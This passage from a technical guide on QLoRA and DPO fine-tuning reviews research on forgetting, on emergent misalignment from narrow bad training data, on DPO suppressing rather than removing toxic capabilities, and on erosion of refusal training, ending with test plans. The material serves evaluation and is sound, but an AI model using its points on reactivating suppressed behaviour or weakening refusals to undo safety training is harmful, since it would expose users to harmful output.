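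The DPO loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset. Training still changes the model's behaviour on those prompts because the adapters act on every prompt. The change is often what the practitioner wanted, since nobody could write preference pairs for every question a user might ask. Rafailov and colleagues called their test on news articles initial evidence and left open how well DPO generalises more broadly.

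### The frozen base and the running model

Switching off an unmerged adapter restores the quantised base model exactly, not the 16-bit original. If someone merged the SFT adapter before DPO, switching off the DPO adapter restores the SFT model instead. After a final merge, the adapter can no longer be switched off, and subtracting the product of its matrices from the merged weights may not recover the old values exactly because the merge rounded them.

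The base model's abilities can deteriorate with the adapter on, even though the base weights are unchanged. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) measured this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by training Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. They used either up to 20 billion tokens of unlabelled text or question-and-answer datasets of 73 million and 103 million tokens. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

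The team measured the new skill with programming problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured old skills by average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA (rank 256) | Old skills, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
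| Code, unlabelled text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, unlabelled text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the old-skill scores don't always come from the same point in training. Guessing would score about 33% on the old-skill tests, so the fully fine-tuned code model, at 41.4%, had lost most of what those tests measure. LoRA forgot less, but the rank-64 model that produced the 50.9% figure had also learned less, scoring 41.7% on the programming problems after four epochs. In mathematics, rank-256 LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

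Forgetting tended to get worse as training went on, and the question-and-answer runs lasted up to 16 epochs, so a QLoRA project with one or two epochs on a few thousand examples should forget much less. But "LoRA forgets less" only means less than full fine-tuning, and the model can still forget too much.

### Why LoRA sometimes forgets more

The advantage isn't guaranteed either. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked at how the two methods change the weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

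W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u, with a strength set by its singular value, σ. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest parts and kept their directions. LoRA added strong new parts, which the researchers call intruder dimensions, with directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix.

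A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold. A vector can have low similarity with all of them because it can be a mixture of many. In 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all the pretrained singular vectors has a similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each.

The researchers found intruders in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256. They found none when training on mathematics at rank 2,048, where LoRA behaved much like full fine-tuning. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 mathematics model, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Much of the forgetting was therefore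 unnecessary for learning the new task.

The amount of forgetting also depended on settings that barely affected the new skill. In RoBERTa-base, a small language-understanding model, high learning rates produced more intruders, and LoRA then caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 for all ranks caused more forgetting than setting α = 2r, but both gave about the same accuracy on the target task, so someone choosing settings by that accuracy alone would not notice the difference.

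Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, offer an explanation. They calculate, from a layer's pretrained weights, how strong an update must be before it creates an intruder. LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its update over many and stays far below this threshold in every layer. When they compared updates of equal overall size, the layers that crossed the threshold accounted for the forgetting. A rule based on the threshold reduced forgetting by 62% in their most fragile model without harming performance on the task.

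Forgetting is a particular risk when a model is trained repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in turn, merging the adapter after each task and starting a new one. The LoRA models lost earlier skills much faster than the fully fine-tuned ones, and those with the lowest ranks did worst. Merging the SFT adapter and training a new one for DPO follows the same pattern, but with only two phases, and the DPO phase usually makes very small updates. Nobody seems to have measured whether two phases are enough to cause significant forgetting.

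The evidence is mixed on whether a lower LoRA rank reduces forgetting. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, models trained with lower ranks forgot less. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model, where raising the rank helps only until it matches the complexity of the new task, while forgetting continues to grow. These results are hard to reconcile with the six-task experiment, where models with low ranks forgot the most. Choosing a low rank therefore does not remove the need to test old skills.

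### Small adapters can cause broad changes

It seems natural that an adapter with few parameters can make only a small change, but size limits the wrong thing. For an input x, a rank-1 adapter adds

α · B(Ax)

to a layer's output, where Ax is a single number and B is a fixed direction. The rank limits how many independent directions the adapter can add. It doesn't limit how many prompts are affected, or how strongly. If A responds to something that nearly every prompt contains, the adapter pushes nearly every answer in the same direction.

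Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it harmful in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave on unrelated questions, while similar training on control data did not. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 adapters on only nine layers. Even if the adapters covered every linear matrix in those layers, they would have fewer than a million parameters, compared with the model's 14 billion.

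Soligo and colleagues also found that models misaligned in different ways developed similar internal representations of misalignment. This suggests that a small adapter can have a broad effect by strengthening something the model already represents, which needs far fewer parameters than learning it from scratch. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), isolates a representation of general misalignment that could be useful for monitoring.

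Later work confirms the basic effect but makes some claims about it less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between harmful and sound financial advice when training the same Qwen model. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had an AI judge score them. Training on harmful advice again led to broader misbehaviour, both with a rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters.

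About 40 examples of sound advice seemed to repair the model and protect it against further harmful training in a test where the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick repair largely disappeared, and further harmful training could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between sudden changes in the adapter's weights and changes in the model's behaviour, so inspecting an adapter can't replace testing the model. These results come from one model and mainly one kind of data. The tests also used only eight questions, and sampling more answers to each doesn't make up for having so few.

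One theory is that low-rank training makes the problem worse. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that a constrained adapter may change the model's whole personality more easily than it learns a narrow skill. Rao and colleagues found the effect at both ranks they tested, which gives this theory little support, but they didn't test full fine-tuning.

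All of these experiments used SFT on deliberately bad examples, so they don't imply that ordinary data will cause broad misbehaviour. They do show that a few bad examples of one type deserve attention even if the application will never involve that subject, and that testing the model only on the target task can't reveal everything that training changed.

### Whether DPO removes unwanted behaviour

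A model that stops producing bad answers after DPO may still be able to produce them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this with toxic language in GPT-2 medium and Llama2-7b in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to find the direction that represents toxicity, then looked for weight vectors that point in this direction and make toxic words more likely.

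DPO training on 24,576 generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights had hardly changed, and all of them, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before training. In GPT-2, many small learned shifts across the layers kept activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors, while in Llama2 the gating mechanism turned the vectors off. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability rather than removed it, and confirmed this by reactivating the vectors, which brought the toxic behaviour back.

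The second experiment is the stronger evidence because it restored the behaviour without teaching it again, which proves that the ability remained. Similar weights alone don't prove this, since rank-1 adapters show that a tiny change in weights can have a large effect.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, later corrected part of this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). To test how much of the effect came from the toxic neurons, they took each model before DPO and set only those neurons' activations to their post-DPO values. If the neurons were responsible, this alone should have made the model much less toxic.

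| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 most toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

Most of the improvement came from small shifts spread across the other neurons. Roughly half of all neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a small net reduction. The revised account therefore attributes the improvement to a delicate balance across the whole network rather than to the suppression of a few neurons. It still supports the claim that DPO leaves the underlying capability in place.

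These experiments concern toxic continuations in pretrained models, so the details may differ for chat models and other behaviours. But it hardly takes an experiment to show that a QLoRA model keeps its earlier abilities, because the quantised base is unchanged under the adapter. Anyone with the separate files can run that base alone. A developer can say that the model produces a certain kind of answer less often under tested conditions, but not that it can no longer produce such answers.

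### What happens to earlier safety training

Many projects start from an instruction-tuned model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is also a learned behaviour, and the SFT loss does nothing to preserve it if the new examples contain no refusals. Preference training can weaken it too, as likelihood displacement did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

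Safety training may be easier to disturb than other skills. Qi and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that aligned models differ from their predecessors mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. If refusing depends largely on how an answer begins, training on harmless examples with a different style could also affect it. Ji and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that models tended to revert towards their pretraining behaviour, more strongly when the model and its pretraining data were larger.

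The loss isn't inevitable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, the 2026 study that compared DPO at ranks 16 and 64, suggests that safety training can survive later training for helpfulness. The outcome probably depends on the model, the data and the amount of training. A developer can't assume that the original model's published safety results still apply, even if the new data look harmless. Including some appropriate refusals in both the SFT examples and the preference pairs is a sensible precaution, but the resulting model still needs testing.

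### Tests that support each claim

Each claim about the finished model needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Comparison | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer its answers | Blind comparison of answers to held-out prompts, and accuracy on held-out pairs | SFT model | A clear majority of wins, including among answers of similar length |
| It refuses when it should | Harmful requests of several kinds | Adapter off, and SFT model | No fall in refusals |
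| It doesn't refuse too much | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Adapter off, and SFT model | No rise in refusals |
| It kept its old skills | General knowledge, reasoning and writing tasks unrelated to the training data | Adapter off | Any loss is smaller than a limit set in advance |
| It behaves well on unfamiliar prompts | New topics, styles and lengths, with several answers to each prompt | Adapter off | No new harmful or strange behaviour |

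The two refusal tests should be run together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Even together, they are not enough to detect emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal of it on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because the misaligned models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The test on unfamiliar prompts should therefore include ordinary open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, and someone should read the answers.

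Held-out preference pairs should use prompts that appear nowhere in the training set, rather than new answers to training prompts. Multiple-choice tests of skills the model had before fine-tuning are quick to run but can miss problems in longer answers. Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured the model's loss on pretraining-style text, a sensitive measure of forgetting that needs no labels.

QLoRA makes it easy to compare the model with its adapter on and off, which makes the other tests more informative. Both versions use the same rounded weights, so any difference comes from training and not from the 4-bit compression. If the SFT adapter was merged into the base earlier, switching off the current adapter gives the SFT model, so the tests also need the original base, ideally at the same precision. A base model without instruction tuning is a poor comparison for refusals because it may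 not answer in a chat format.

Running both versions on the same prompts also reduces noise. Suppose the adapter makes the answer worse on 14 of 200 old-skill prompts, better on 4, and makes no difference on the rest. If the adapter had no overall effect, a split at least this uneven among 18 changed answers would occur about 3% of the time. A 5-point gap between two separate average scores would be much less convincing.

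Detecting rare failures takes many test prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent prompts without a failure, so a clean result on 300 prompts suggests a failure rate below roughly 1% for that kind of prompt. At 100,000 similar requests a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures daily. A clean result is also little evidence of how the model will handle people who deliberately search for a weakness, since their prompts are not a random sample.

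A merged or newly quantised release needs its own refusal tests.
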